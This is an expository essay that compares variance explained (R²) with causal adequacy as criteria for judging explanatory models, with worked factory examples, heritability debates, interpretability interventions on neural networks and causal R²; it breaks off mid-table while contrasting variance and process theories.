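# Variance explained and causal adequacy as criteria for comparing explanatory models

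## Basic terms for prediction, causation and intervention

Variance explained measures how much of the variation in an outcome a model's predictions account for. Geneticists, social scientists and, more recently, researchers who study artificial neural networks have used it to rank competing explanations, preferring those that account for more of the variation. Causal adequacy is how accurately an explanation predicts what would happen if someone intervened to change part of the system. The same explanation often does well on both, but an explanation can also fit the data almost perfectly and be badly wrong about the effects of interventions.

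An explanatory model is a simplified account of why a system behaves as it does. Suppose that workers at a factory fall ill to varying degrees, and there are two such models of their illness. One relates each worker's illness to the amount of solvent in the air at that worker's bench. The other relates it to the severity of a rash on the worker's hands, and it fits much better. That is enough for a nurse who wants to guess which workers are sickest, but the manager has to choose between a ventilation system and a supply of skin cream. If the solvent causes the illness and the rash is only a symptom of it, the solvent model is the better explanation even though it fits less well.

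### Variance and R²

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean: Var(Y) = E[(Y − E(Y))²], where E stands for the average over the population. Now let yᵢ be the observed outcome for case i, ŷᵢ the model's prediction for that case, and ȳ the mean of all the observed outcomes. Variance explained, written R², is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

The numerator of the fraction is the sum of the model's squared errors, and the denominator is the sum of the squared errors from guessing the mean every time. R² is 1 when the model predicts perfectly and 0 when it does no better than the mean. It can be negative if the predictions don't come from a fit to the data at hand. For a straight line fitted by least squares to a single predictor, R² equals r², the square of the correlation between predictor and outcome.

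The formula for R² does not refer to causes. As Shmueli (2010) notes in *To Explain or to Predict?*, R² indicates a level of association, not causation. She writes that social scientists usually test causal theories by fitting regressions to observational data and rely on the theory for the causal interpretation. They then treat R² as a measure of how strong the supposed causal relationship is, even though its value would be the same if the theory were false.

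R² also depends on the data used to compute it. Adding a variable to a least-squares regression can never lower R² on the data used for fitting, because the procedure can always set the new variable's coefficient to zero. In practice, chance correlations raise R² a little, so even the last digit of each worker's phone number will appear to explain some of the illness. The usual remedy is to hold back some cases, fit the model to the rest, and compute R² on the held-back cases. A model that does much better on the fitting data than on the held-back data has overfitted, meaning that it has fitted chance patterns in the sample.

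Fit on new data is a better measure of predictive accuracy than fit on the data used to estimate the model, but the true model can still score worse than a false one. Shmueli uses a standard decomposition to show why. The expected squared error on a new case is the sum of the noise that no model could predict, the squared bias from having the wrong form of model, and the variance from estimating the model on a limited sample. Suppose Y = 0.1X + e, where X and e are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and a researcher has 25 cases. Leaving X out is a mistake about the causes, and it adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected squared error. Keeping X means estimating its coefficient from 25 noisy cases, which adds about 1/25 = 0.04. The false model therefore predicts better until the researcher has roughly a hundred cases.

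A model can also be right about causes but useless for forecasting. Shmueli gives the example of a model of airfares that uses the oil price on the same date. The model may capture a real effect, but forecasting next month's fares with it requires next month's oil price, which is not yet known.

None of this helps the factory manager, who plans to change the process that produced the data. Testing on held-back data shows whether a pattern continues in further cases from the same unchanged process. The held-back workers got their rashes in the same way as everyone else, so the rash will predict their illness just as well.

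### Structural equations and interventions

Ordinary probability has no notation for an intervention, in which someone alters the conditions that produced a distribution. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, argues that even a precisely known joint distribution of symptoms and diseases is not enough to determine whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease. The laws of probability do not determine how a distribution changes under an intervention. Predicting that change requires assumptions about which relationships stay the same.

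Structural equations are a way of writing those assumptions down. Take

y = βx + u

with x for the severity of a disease, y for the severity of a symptom, and u for everything else that affects the symptom. As algebra, this is the same equation as x = (y − u)/β. As a structural equation it is not. It describes a one-way assignment: the values of x and u settle the value of y, and y has no part in settling x. The geneticist Sewall Wright, who worked out the approach in the 1920s, added a diagram with an arrow from cause to effect to keep the direction in view. A missing arrow matters as much as a drawn one. If no arrow runs from symptom to disease, the modeller is committed to the claim that altering the symptom leaves the disease alone.

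Pearl distinguishes the structural term u from the regression residual it resembles. The structural u stands for real factors, which may well be correlated with x. A regression residual is what remains after fitting, and least squares makes it uncorrelated with the predictors whatever the causes are. This lack of correlation is therefore no evidence that the model's causal arrows point the right way.

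An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside and leaves the rest of the mechanism unchanged. Pearl represents this, written do(X = x), by replacing the equation that determines the variable with a constant and keeping all the other equations. P(Y | X = x) describes illness among workers whose benches happen to have solvent level x, whereas P(Y | do(X = x)) describes the illness that would follow if someone brought every bench to level x. A randomised experiment estimates the second quantity directly. Leaving the rest of the mechanism unchanged is a demanding condition, however. If a ventilation system lowers solvent levels but also makes the factory cold, the recovery rate afterwards reflects both changes.

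### Causal adequacy, weaker and stronger

An explanatory model is causally adequate in the weaker sense to the extent that it correctly predicts the outcomes of a stated set of interventions. The definition includes the set because a model may correctly predict the effects of ventilation but not those of skin cream.

In the stronger sense, the model must also get the intermediate steps right. Imagine two toxicologists who agree that solvent in the air causes the illness and on how much illness each unit causes. One thinks the workers breathe it in, while the other thinks it settles on the benches and enters through the skin. If the manager halves the solvent level, both correctly predict the same recovery, but if the manager hands out masks, their predictions differ, because masks act on inhalation, which is an intermediate step in only the first toxicologist's model.

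The stronger sense is therefore largely the weaker one with a longer list of interventions, including some inside the process. There is no general rule for how long the list needs to be. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the term "equivalence class" for hypotheses that no one can tell apart with the interactions available to them. Their example is two iron filings, one of them magnetised. No one can tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but anyone can with a magnet. The toxicologists' theories are likewise indistinguishable until someone thinks to test them with masks.

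### A worked example

Let X be the solvent level at a worker's bench, Y the severity of the illness and S the severity of the rash, each measured from its own mean. The true structural equations are these:

- X comes from outside the system and has variance 1.
- Y = X + e, where e has variance 1.
- S = Y + u, where u has variance 0.25.

X, e and u are independent of one another. The rash is thus a consequence of the illness, with a little noise added.

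So Var(Y) = 1 + 1 = 2 and Var(S) = 2 + 0.25 = 2.25. The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is 1 for X and Y, and 2 for S and Y. With a single predictor, R² is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances. X alone gives an R² of 1²/(1 × 2) = 0.5, and S alone gives 2²/(2.25 × 2) ≈ 0.89.

With both predictors in hand, the only thing left to guess about Y is e. The difference S − X equals e + u, and since e contributes 1 of the 1.25 units of variance in that sum, the best linear guess at e is 0.8 times the difference. The fitted equation is therefore

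Ŷ = X + 0.8(S − X) = 0.2X + 0.8S

The leftover variance is 0.2 out of a total of 2, so R² = 0.9. Adding the rash to the model reduces the coefficient on solvent from 1 to 0.2.

An intervention that raises X by one unit raises Y by one, according to the second equation. Setting S to any value means deleting the third equation. This leaves Y unchanged, because S does not appear in the equation for Y. The table compares these results with what someone would expect if they interpreted each fitted coefficient as an effect.

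| Predictors in the model | R² | Expected change in Y from raising X by one | Expected change in Y from raising S by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| S | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 |
| X and S | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| True effect | | 1 | 0 |

The model with the lowest R² is the only one that is right about both interventions.

The two-predictor equation still predicts illness (Y) correctly after the new ventilation changes solvent exposure (X), provided one observes the rash (S) after the change. For each one-unit change in X, S and Y also change by one unit in the same direction, which matches the equation's prediction of 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. However, 0.2 is not the effect of solvent on illness, and using skin cream to reduce the rash by one unit cannot be expected to reduce illness by 0.8.

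A more accurate symptom shrinks the coefficient on X further and raises R². If u has variance v, the coefficient is v/(1 + v) and R² is 1 − v/(2(1 + v)). With v = 1, the coefficient is 0.5 and R² is 0.75. With v = 0.01, the coefficient is about 0.01 and R² is 0.995. Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, derives the general result for a cause, its effect and a consequence of that effect. If α is the correlation between X and Y, and δ the correlation between Y and S, adding S to the regression reduces the coefficient on X from α to α(1 − δ²)/(1 − α²δ²). In the example above, α² = 0.5 and δ² = 8/9, so the formula gives the same reduction to a fifth of the original coefficient.

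Economists call a variable like S a "bad control" because including it pulls a coefficient away from the effect it should measure. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) sorts about eighteen kinds of control by their diagrams and classes a consequence of the outcome as a bad one. Including S distorts the estimated size of the effect, but the paper notes that it does no harm if X has no effect on Y, so a researcher may still use the larger regression to test whether the effect is zero.

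Adding a control variable to a regression can completely hide a real effect. The online chapter *Bad Controls* includes a simulation of 10,000 cases in which X causes Y with a coefficient of 1, and a third variable is the sum of X, Y and noise. Adding the third variable to the regression raises R² from 0.51 to 0.76 but reduces the coefficient on X from 1.03 to zero. A researcher who chose the regression with the better fit would wrongly conclude that X has no effect on Y.

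Careful researchers sometimes accept a worse fit when their goal is to explain an outcome. Shmueli describes a study of 461 coin auctions on eBay, in which Lucking-Reiley and colleagues wanted to know what determines the final price. They left out the number of bidders, although it probably affects the price, because it is itself a result of the bidders' choices. In a contest that the film-rental company Netflix launched in 2006 to better predict its users' ratings, one of the leading teams found it useful to know which films a user had chosen to rate, whatever the rating. That choice is plausibly a symptom of taste, but this was no reason to leave it out because the goal was prediction.

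Shmueli argues that the better-predicting model can serve as a benchmark in explanatory work. If an explanatory model predicts far less well than the benchmark, there is probably something substantial left to discover. That seems right as a rule of thumb, but researchers also need to check where the benchmark's accuracy comes from. In the factory example, a researcher who saw the gap between 0.5 and 0.9 would look for a missing cause, but the rash scores so well only because it is the illness with some noise added.

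### Equal fit with opposite arrows

In the factory example the wrong model had the higher R². There is a starker case, in which two models fit equally well and disagree about every intervention. The squared correlation between X and Y is

r² = Cov(X, Y)² / (Var(X) × Var(Y))

In a linear regression with one predictor, swapping the predictor and the outcome does not change R². For example, regressing illness on solvent exposure gives a different slope from regressing solvent exposure on illness, but the same R².

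Without the rash, the two remaining variables have Var(X) = 1, Var(Y) = 2 and a covariance of 1. In the true model, Y = X + e, but two other models give the same variances and covariance. In the first, Y comes from outside the model with variance 2, and X = 0.5Y + w, where w has variance 0.5. (Perhaps sicker workers handle the solvent more clumsily.) Var(X) is then 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 = 1, and the covariance is 0.5 × 2 = 1. In the second, X and Y have a hidden common cause C with variance 1, such as the age of the building. X is 0.8C plus noise of variance 0.36, and Y is 1.25C plus noise of variance 0.4375.

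| Story | r² | Effect on Y of raising X by one | Effect on X of raising Y by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Y causes X | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C causes both | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If the noise terms follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, all three stories imply the same joint distribution of X and Y in every detail, and a million further workers would not help anyone choose. Such models are observationally equivalent. (With noise of other shapes, statisticians can sometimes recover the direction, though not from R².)

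Observational data can rule out some causal explanations when there are more variables. If solvent causes illness and illness causes the rash, a researcher should find no remaining association between solvent and rash among workers with equal illness. If the solvent also irritated the skin directly, an association would normally remain. But the reversed chain, from rash to illness to solvent, passes the same test, and so does an explanation in which illness causes both of the others. Pearl argues more generally that every causal conclusion from observational data depends on some causal assumption that those data cannot test. Common sense often provides that assumption, as with the rash, but it helps much less with a system whose parts nobody has names for.

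### Layers, activations and changes to a running network

An artificial neural network is such a system, and it turns an input into an output through a stack of layers. Joshi and colleagues write this as a⁽⁰⁾ = x and a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾). Each layer applies a function to the vector of numbers from the layer before, and the last vector is the output. The vector that a layer computes for a given input is called an activation. A network that continues text first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation for every token at every layer. Engineers choose the general form of the functions, and an automatic training procedure sets the numbers inside them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how these systems learn but not what they learn. A causal researcher therefore has every structural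 equation in exact form, but no one knows what most of the intermediate quantities stand for.

Researchers can record any activation while the network runs. They can also change it and let the rest of the computation proceed, which *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) treats as an intervention in exactly the do(X = x) sense. Ablation removes an activation to test whether the behaviour depends on it. The simplest method is to overwrite the activation with zeros, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) considers replacing the activation with its average over a dataset slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Patching replaces an activation with the one the network computed for a different input, to test whether that activation is enough to produce a behaviour. In an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan et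 al., 2026), the network answers "Paris" to a prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower and "Rome" to a matching prompt about the Colosseum. When the researcher repeats the Colosseum prompt with a single activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run, the answer changes to "Paris".

That outcome is a fact about one intervention, and predicting it gives an explanatory model some causal adequacy in the weaker sense. The claim that the network ordinarily looks up a landmark's city at that point in its layers belongs to the stronger sense and needs further premises, including that the patch did not activate a parallel route that is normally inactive. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) complain that researchers seldom write such premises down. Of the ten papers they examined on the inner workings of networks, none had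 a section devoted to these premises, though six discussed some of them in part. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers by hand, so the count can't be used as an estimate for the whole field.

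## Variance shares as a measure of a cause's importance, from the 1920s onward

Karl Pearson, who developed the correlation coefficient, did not intend it to measure causes. In the 1911 edition of *The Grammar of Science* he called causation a "fetish" and hoped that correlation would replace it. Northcott (2005), in *Pearson's Wrong Turning*, points out that scientists kept looking for causes but also kept Pearson's formula. When they already believe that X causes Y, they find it hard not to read r² as a measure of how strongly X causes Y.

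Path analysis, which Sewall Wright published in 1921, encouraged people to read variance shares as measures of a cause's importance. The method represents causes with arrows and structural equations, and its users commonly rescale every variable to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With a single cause, Y = bX + U, and U independent of X, the variance of Y is b² plus the variance of U. The total has to be 1, so the variance of U is 1 − b², and the two numbers look like the shares due to X and to everything else. Wright offered the method as a way to measure each cause's influence, including the relative influence of heredity and environment. But the calculation assumes the diagram is correct and hardly tests it. A reader commenting on Gelman (2024), *This well-known paradox of R-squared is still buggin me*, quotes a critic who replied in 1922 that no one could draw up a fairly simple diagram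 in advance and expect it to represent how the variables really act on one another. Freedman (1987), in *As Others See Us*, made much the same complaint about the social scientists who later took up the method.

R. A. Fisher's analysis of variance, which dates from the same period, divides up the variation directly. In genetics, as Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, sets it out, the method splits an individual's departure from the population mean m into four parts:

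Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e

Y is the individual's score on some trait, such as height. G is the average score of everyone with the same genotype, and E is the average score of everyone in the same environment. GE is whatever is peculiar to that combination of genotype and environment, and e is the individual remainder. If genotypes and environments are independent, the variances of the four parts add up to the variance of Y. Geneticists call G's share of the variance of Y the heritability of the trait.

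### Why the shares belong to one population

In a paper first published in 1974, Lewontin criticized the use of these shares as a guide to causes. The psychologist Arthur Jensen had argued in 1969 that IQ was about 80% heritable, and that environment therefore could not account for the gap in average scores between black and white Americans. Others took high heritability to mean that better schools or clinics would do little good. Lewontin replied that a trait can have a heritability of 1 and still change completely when the environment changes, since otherwise inherited disorders of metabolism would be incurable.

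Lewontin points out that if two men each lay bricks for a wall, their contributions can be measured by counting bricks. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks would be absurd. Genes and environment combine like bricks and mortar, so a man's height can't be divided into inches from his genes and inches from his environment. The analysis of variance instead measures how much of the *difference* among people's heights goes with differences in their genes. This can be measured, but Lewontin argues that the result holds only for a particular population at a particular time.

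The simplest case is Y = A + B, with A and B independent. If A has a variance of 9 and B a variance of 1, then A accounts for 90% of the variance of Y. In another population, where A has a variance of 1 and B a variance of 9, A accounts for 10%. The law is the same in both places, and adding one unit to A adds one unit to Y. Shalizi (2012), in *Of Variance Explained; or, Chronicles of Deaths Smoothed*, gives the general formula for a linear law with slope b and noise variance s. If the cause has variance v, then

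R² = b²v / (b²v + s)

which runs from 0 towards 1 as v grows, even though X's effect and the typical size of the prediction errors stay the same.

A small genetic share can therefore mean either that genes have little effect on the trait or that nearly everyone in the population carries the same versions of the genes that matter. A small environmental share is ambiguous in the same way, and anyone planning an intervention needs to know which explanation is right.

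Interaction between causes makes the shares even harder to interpret. Let Y = A × B, where A and B are independent and each is +1 or −1 at even odds. Y averages 0 whether A is +1 or −1, so A has no main effect. Neither does B, and the interaction term accounts for all of the variance. Yet switching either A or B reverses Y in every case. In Freedman's example with only one cause, Y = X² and X is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best-fitting straight line is flat and its R² is 0, although X determines Y exactly.

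Suppose that B is +1 in 90% of cases, while A and the law stay the same. The average of Y becomes 0.8 when A is +1 and −0.8 when A is −1, and A's share of the variance rises from 0 to 64%. Lewontin makes the same point about genetics, where the variance that the method assigns to environment depends on which genotypes are common, and the variance it assigns to genotype depends on which environments are common. He concludes that the method only appears to separate the causes.

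He also criticises Jensen for treating the genetic variance as the variation that would remain if everyone had the same environment. Let A be +1 or −1 as before, and let B be 0, 1 or 2 with equal frequency. The variance of Y = A × B is then 5/3. Setting B to 2 in every case removes one source of variation but raises the variance of Y to 4.

A planner needs the norm of reaction, which is geneticists' term for a table or curve of the trait that each genotype produces in each environment. Lewontin plots such curves from a 1944 study in which Dobzhansky and Spassky measured how well fruit-fly larvae survived at three temperatures. A few genotypes did badly at all three temperatures, but many of the curves cross, so a genotype that does better than another at 16.5 °C may do worse at 25.5 °C. Nobody can draw such curves for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same human genotype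 in a range of environments.

Lewontin accepts that the analysis of variance recovers real causal relationships in one case, when the effects of genotype and environment simply add up. Researchers often assume that they do because this is the simplest hypothesis, because it seems a reasonable first approximation, or because their own data contain little interaction. Lewontin answers that a first approximation is good only near the population's present average, and that a narrow range of environments usually hides interactions that a wider range would reveal. Even when the effects do add up, A's share of the variance can change while the estimated effect of a unit of A stays the same. In Y = A + B, where the effects add up perfectly, A's share still fell from 90% to 10%.

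Lewontin ended by urging geneticists to stop looking for better ways of "estimating useless quantities", but his argument doesn't quite support calling them useless. A variance share that holds for only one population can still help to answer a question about that population, such as why its members differ as much as they do today. It is a poor guide to what would happen to them under a new diet or in a new kind of school.

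### Small shares and large effects

Most researchers worry more about explaining a low percentage of variance than a high one. In *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, Abelson (1985) writes that he had been trained to regard variables that explain tiny shares of variance as unimportant, but an argument about luck in sport led him to calculate how much of the variance in the outcome of a single turn at bat in major-league baseball comes from differences in the batters' skill.

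Abelson coded each turn at bat as 1 for a hit and 0 for a failure. A player's true batting average is the long-run proportion of turns that end in a hit, and he assumed these averages have a mean of 0.270 and a standard deviation of 0.025. The variance due to skill is 0.025² = 0.000625. The total variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a probability of 0.270 is 0.270 × 0.730 = 0.1971. Skill therefore accounts for about 0.32% of the variance.

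Abelson then asked graduate students and faculty in Yale's psychology department who knew something about baseball and variance explained to guess the figure. The median of the 61 guesses was 25%, and only one person guessed too low. James Hanley, a biostatistician, objected in the 1986 draft *At Variance* that the wording of the question might have produced the high guesses, and that Abelson might have got quite different answers by asking how much of the variance was *un*explained. He thought the real lesson was that single yes-or-no outcomes are very hard to predict.

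Abelson's own explanation is that small influences accumulate. A batter comes up hundreds of times in a season, and a team scores by putting several hits together. If each turn is independent of the others, Abelson's figures imply that the chance variance in a player's average over n turns is about 0.1965/n, while the variance due to skill stays at 0.000625. Skill then accounts for about 24% of the variance in averages over 100 turns, which is almost exactly the Yale psychologists' median guess, and about 61% over 500.

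Abelson does not expect small effects to accumulate for variables like summary measures of personality, which do not act through repeated episodes. Promotions at work do repeat, and the online statistics page *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained* cites a demonstration by Martell, Lane and Willis that a sex bias accounting for 1% of the variance in promotions could lead to large differences in how many men and women reach the top of a company.

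Adding up over people has a similar effect to adding up over time. Gelman considers two states of equal size, one of which votes 55% Republican and the other 45%. Knowing a voter's state moves the predicted probability of a Republican vote only 0.05 away from one half, while the vote has a standard deviation of 0.5, so R² is 0.05²/0.5² = 1%. The state therefore explains little of the variation in individual votes, even though it predicts very well which party wins there.

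Aspirin is the best-known medical example. *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained*, using figures from Rosenthal, reports that aspirin cut the risk of a heart attack roughly in half but accounted for 0.0011 of the variance. The share is so small mainly because heart attacks were rare. Suppose that 2% of people in an untreated group have a heart attack, compared with 1% in a treated group of the same size. The variance between the groups is 0.005² = 0.000025, the total variance is 0.015 × 0.985 ≈ 0.0148, and the ratio is about 0.0017. At these rates, aspirin will probably make no difference to any one person, but it would prevent ten thousand heart attacks among a million people. Aspirin is the opposite of the rash in the factory example, which had a high R² but no effect on the illness.

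### The dispute over R² in political science

Political scientists argued about these matters through the 1980s. In his 1982 book *Interpreting and Using Regression*, Christopher Achen called R² a "Mulligan Stew" (quoted in Kellermann 2005, *Fun with R2*) of the strength of the cause, the closeness of the fit and the variance of the independent variable. He preferred to report the first two separately, using the slope for causal strength and the standard error of the regression for fit. The standard error of the regression is the typical size of a prediction error, in the outcome's own units.

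King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, supports this with two of Achen's plots. The points lie equally close to the line in both, but R² is 0.5 in the plot where X is more spread out and 0.2 in the other. King also offers mock advice to anyone who only wants a high R², which is to use predictors that closely resemble the outcome, or best of all the outcome itself, which guarantees an R² of 1. Last year's value of the outcome usually gives a high R² too. He says researchers should look at a variable's coefficient in natural units to see how much the variable matters, and at the standard error to judge how far to trust the coefficient.

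By 1991 the critics of R² had largely won. Lewis-Beck and Skalaban (1991), in *The R-Squared*, begin their defence of the statistic by admitting that it is out of fashion, and quote Achen's verdict that it "measures nothing of serious importance". Achen and King both replied in the same issue of *Political Analysis*. King (1991), in *Stochastic Variation*, credits his opponents with raising a philosophical question that methodologists had neglected, about the role of systematic and chance variation in statistical models. The answer affects how one reads a low R², which is a sign of unfinished work if the unexplained variation comes from undiscovered causes. But if much of that variation is chance, as in a single turn at bat, the theory may be about as complete as it can get.

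King had already conceded in 1986 that R² is a convenient way to compare two equations for the same outcome, and that a high value is generally good because it often comes with small standard errors. In a separate exchange, King (1991), in *'Truth' Is Stranger Than Prediction, More Questionable Than Causal Inference*, accepted that Robert Luskin had found ways to get useful information out of R². Comparing equations by R² still needs care when the goal is to find causes, since in the factory example it ranks the rash above the solvent.

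King went too far, however, when he wrote that R² estimates nothing because the population has no relevant quantity for it to estimate. In the factory example, solvent exposure accounts for half of the variance in illness among all the workers, and a sample of them would give an estimate of that share. But the share is not a property of the law connecting solvent with illness, and it can differ between factories.

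### The word "explained"

Shalizi thinks the name "variance explained" causes much of the harm. He fitted a smooth curve to daily deaths in Chicago from 1987 to 2000, excluding accidents, using only the date. The curve had an R² of about a third, but he argues that it would be odd to say the date explains how many people died. A model using temperature and air pollution had a lower R², 0.27, although changes in temperature and pollution could conceivably explain changes in mortality. Adding the date to that model raised R² to 0.30, and it would be just as odd to say the date explained the extra 3%.

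The mathematics gives no reason to prefer the pollution model as an explanation. The astrologer could argue that pollution and temperature are only crude proxies for the position of Mars. Shalizi suggests calling R² the proportion of variance "retained" by the predictions, since fitting a regression smooths the data and R² measures how much of the variation remains.

Bob O'Hara replied two days later in *Of Variance Interpreted* (2012), which distinguishes two readings of a regression. On the strict reading, changing the predictor would change the outcome. On the weaker one, the predictor stands in for a cause it closely tracks, as when ornithologists measure a bird's leg bone to represent its body size, or when the day of the week represents the amount of traffic. The strict reading implies that changing the calendar would prevent deaths in Chicago, so a researcher who reads regressions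 that way should not include the date in the model. On the weaker reading, O'Hara sees nothing wrong with saying that the date explains some of the deaths. He says that everyone knows what the phrase means and that nobody misinterprets it in practice.

The distinction is good, but the claim about practice is doubtful. Shmueli complained that social scientists do treat R² as the strength of a causal relationship. Kellermann, who helped teach an introductory statistics course for doctoral students at Harvard, was surprised by how much the students wanted to use R² to judge how good their model was. A proxy can also stop tracking the cause it represents as soon as someone intervenes, which is when a planner most needs it to keep tracking that cause.

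### Northcott's two kinds of causal strength

Northcott thinks that the dispute mixes up two questions. Someone who asks how important diet is as a cause of heart attacks may want to know how it compares with smoking and lack of exercise. Or they may have given up smoking already and want to know how much a better diet would do for them. Northcott calls the answer to the comparative question *relative* causal efficacy, and it depends on how much all the other causes are doing. He calls the answer to the other question *absolute* causal efficacy and defines it as

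E(C & W) − E(C₀ & W)

A cause's contribution to the level of an effect is the effect's level with the cause C present, minus its level with the cause at some baseline C₀, while the background conditions W stay the same. R² is at best a measure of relative efficacy, and even then it measures the cause's contribution to the *variance* of the effect. People are usually more interested in the level. Smokers, for example, care more about how long they can expect to live than about the variance of life expectancy.

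He illustrates this with two teams of five footballers, one on a gusty mountain pass and the other on a prairie with a steady breeze. The kicks are identical, the average wind is the same, and a ball's acceleration is the sum of the kick and the wind.

| Team | Average kick | Average wind | Variance of kicks | Variance of wind | r² for kicks | r² for wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain | 12 | 15 | 18 | 50 | 0.143 | 0.691 |
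| Prairie | 12 | 15 | 18 | 2 | 0.891 | 0.018 |

Kicking contributes 12 units of an average total of 27 in both places, but its r² is six times as high on the prairie. Swapping the teams would change nothing, because they kick equally hard, so the difference of about 0.75 between the two r² values would mislead a manager trying to predict the effect of a swap.

A researcher interested in variance itself can use it as the effect in Northcott's formula. On the mountain, the total acceleration has a variance of 56, and without the kicks it would be 50, so kicking accounts for 6/56, or 0.107. On the prairie, the total variance is 17.6, and without the wind it would be 18, so the wind's score is −0.023. The score is negative because the wind happens to blow a little harder for the weaker kickers, which slightly evens out the results. An r² can never be negative, so it cannot show that a cause reduces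 variation.

Northcott (2012), in *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, applies the absolute measure to causes that interact. In an invented example, college raises earnings from 3 units to 7 for white workers and from 2 to 3 for black workers. For a white graduate, going to college makes a difference of 4 units, and so does being white rather than black. These differences add up to 8 units, more than the 7 the person earns. Northcott sees no contradiction, because in his view causes do not divide a fixed total of credit. The drawback of his approach is that a cause's strength depends on the baseline and the background conditions, and measuring it requires knowing what would have happened in circumstances that did not occur.

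### Causal R²

Stratton and Thor (2026), in *The Explanatory Power of Causal Effects*, keep the idea of a share but change the model whose fit they measure. Ordinary R², in its general form, measures the fit of the best predictions that anyone could make from X. Causal R², or CR², puts a constraint on the predictions. The difference between the predictions for any two values of X has to equal the average effect of moving the whole population from one value to the other. Among the models that satisfy this, Stratton and Thor take the one with the smallest average squared error, which they write Y_C, and define

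CR² = 1 − E[(Y − Y_C)²] / Var(Y)

For a single cause with a linear effect, this simplifies to

CR² = R² − (Var(X) / Var(Y)) × (β_P − β_C)²

where β_P is the slope in observational data and β_C is the slope in an experiment that assigns X at random. In the factory example, the rash has an R² of 0.89 and an observational slope of 0.89, but the experimental slope would be 0. The formula gives 0.89 − (2.25/2) × 0.89² = 0. The two slopes for solvent are both 1, so its CR² is the same as its R², 0.5. Causal R² therefore ranks the two models correctly.

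Calculating CR² requires both experimental and observational data. The experiment gives the effect of X on Y, and the observational data give the spread of X and Y in the population. The average effect must be the same in the experiment as in the population. Unless the researcher assumes a particular shape for the effect, such as a straight line, the experiment must also cover every value of X that occurs in the population. Without an experiment, ordinary R² still gives an upper limit on CR², so a variable that predicts little of the variation cannot causally explain much of it in this sense.

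Stratton and Thor apply the measure to Project STAR, an experiment that assigned more than 10,000 pupils to classes of different sizes. In comparable schools outside the experiment, class size predicted about 8% of the variance in reading scores but causally explained only about 3%. The observational slope was about five times the experimental one, which suggests that pupils in smaller classes had other advantages.

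Of the 3%, only about 0.3 percentage points come from class size acting alone, given an R² of 8% and a slope five times too steep. The rest arises because small classes and other advantages tend to go to the same pupils, which widens the gap between high and low scores. Removing the effect of class size would also remove that extra widening, so it is reasonable to count it. But CR² then depends on how the causes are correlated in the population, as well as on how much each one varies.

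Lewontin's objection thus still applies. In Y = A + B, with A and B independent, the causal R² of A is 90% in one population and 10% in the other, exactly like the ordinary one. Stratton and Thor accept this and say that the measure is primarily for explaining existing differences, not for predicting the results of a policy. If all workers had the same education, education would explain none of the variation in their wages, however much it raised them. (Causes that do not vary are central to the sociologist Stanley Lieberson's critique of variance explained.)

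Their study of salt and blood pressure combined the effects measured in an American trial with data from a British dietary survey, assuming that salt has the same effects in both countries. Salt causally explained 6.8% of the variation in blood pressure among men but only 0.8% among women, although its effect was, if anything, slightly larger in women. The percentages differed partly because men's salt intake varied more and their blood pressure varied less. Women who ate more salt also tended to have other characteristics that lowered their blood pressure, which hid part of salt's effect. A doctor who used the two percentages to decide whom to advise against salt would wrongly neglect women.

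Interactions also remain a problem. In Y = A × B with even odds, switching A has an average effect of zero because it raises Y in half the cases and lowers it in the other half. A and B therefore each have a causal R² of 0, although together they have a causal R² of 1. Stratton and Thor count only average effects because, they argue, there is no principled way to assign an interaction to one cause or the other.

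Causal R² can also fall when a researcher measures more causes. Suppose that a room's temperature depends on the number of people in it, the weather and the heating, and that the heating exactly cancels the weather. The temperature then varies only with the number of people, which has a causal R² of 1 by itself. If the weather alone would cause as much variation as the number of people does, adding it to the model lowers the causal R² to 0, because the model now predicts changes that the heating prevents. Adding the heating raises it back to 1. Stratton and Thor use an example of this form to prove that any measure of causally explained variation can drop in this way if it meets two modest conditions. It must equal 1 when the researcher has measured every cause, and it must be below 1 when the data are enough to tell that some cause is missing.

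## Mohr's distinction between variance theories and process theories (1982)

R² and causal R² apply only to explanations that predict the value of an outcome, and many explanations don't. An investigator might explain a factory fire by reporting that a worker left a heater on, that a drum of solvent then leaked, and that the sprinklers failed. The report may be right in every detail without predicting how much of the building burned. In *Explaining organizational behavior*, the political scientist Lawrence Mohr (1982) called explanations of this form process theories. They give a sequence of events leading to an outcome, each necessary but not sufficient for it. Mohr distinguished them from variance theories, which relate levels of an outcome variable to levels of other variables, as a regression does.

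### Malaria explained both ways

*A Respecification and Extension of the DeLone and McLean Model* (Seddon, 1997) retells Mohr's example of a process, the spread of malaria. A mosquito bites someone who has the disease. The parasites breed in its stomach, and after a few weeks their offspring enter the mosquito's saliva. The mosquito then bites a second person and passes the parasites on. They mature over the next two weeks or so, and the second person falls ill.

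A variance theory of the same disease might compare a few hundred villages. The outcome would be the number of cases per thousand people, and the predictors might be rainfall, mosquito density and the share of people who sleep under nets. The fitted equation would give the expected change in cases for each ten-percentage-point increase in net use, without representing any particular bite.

| | Variance theory | Process theory |
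|---|---|---|
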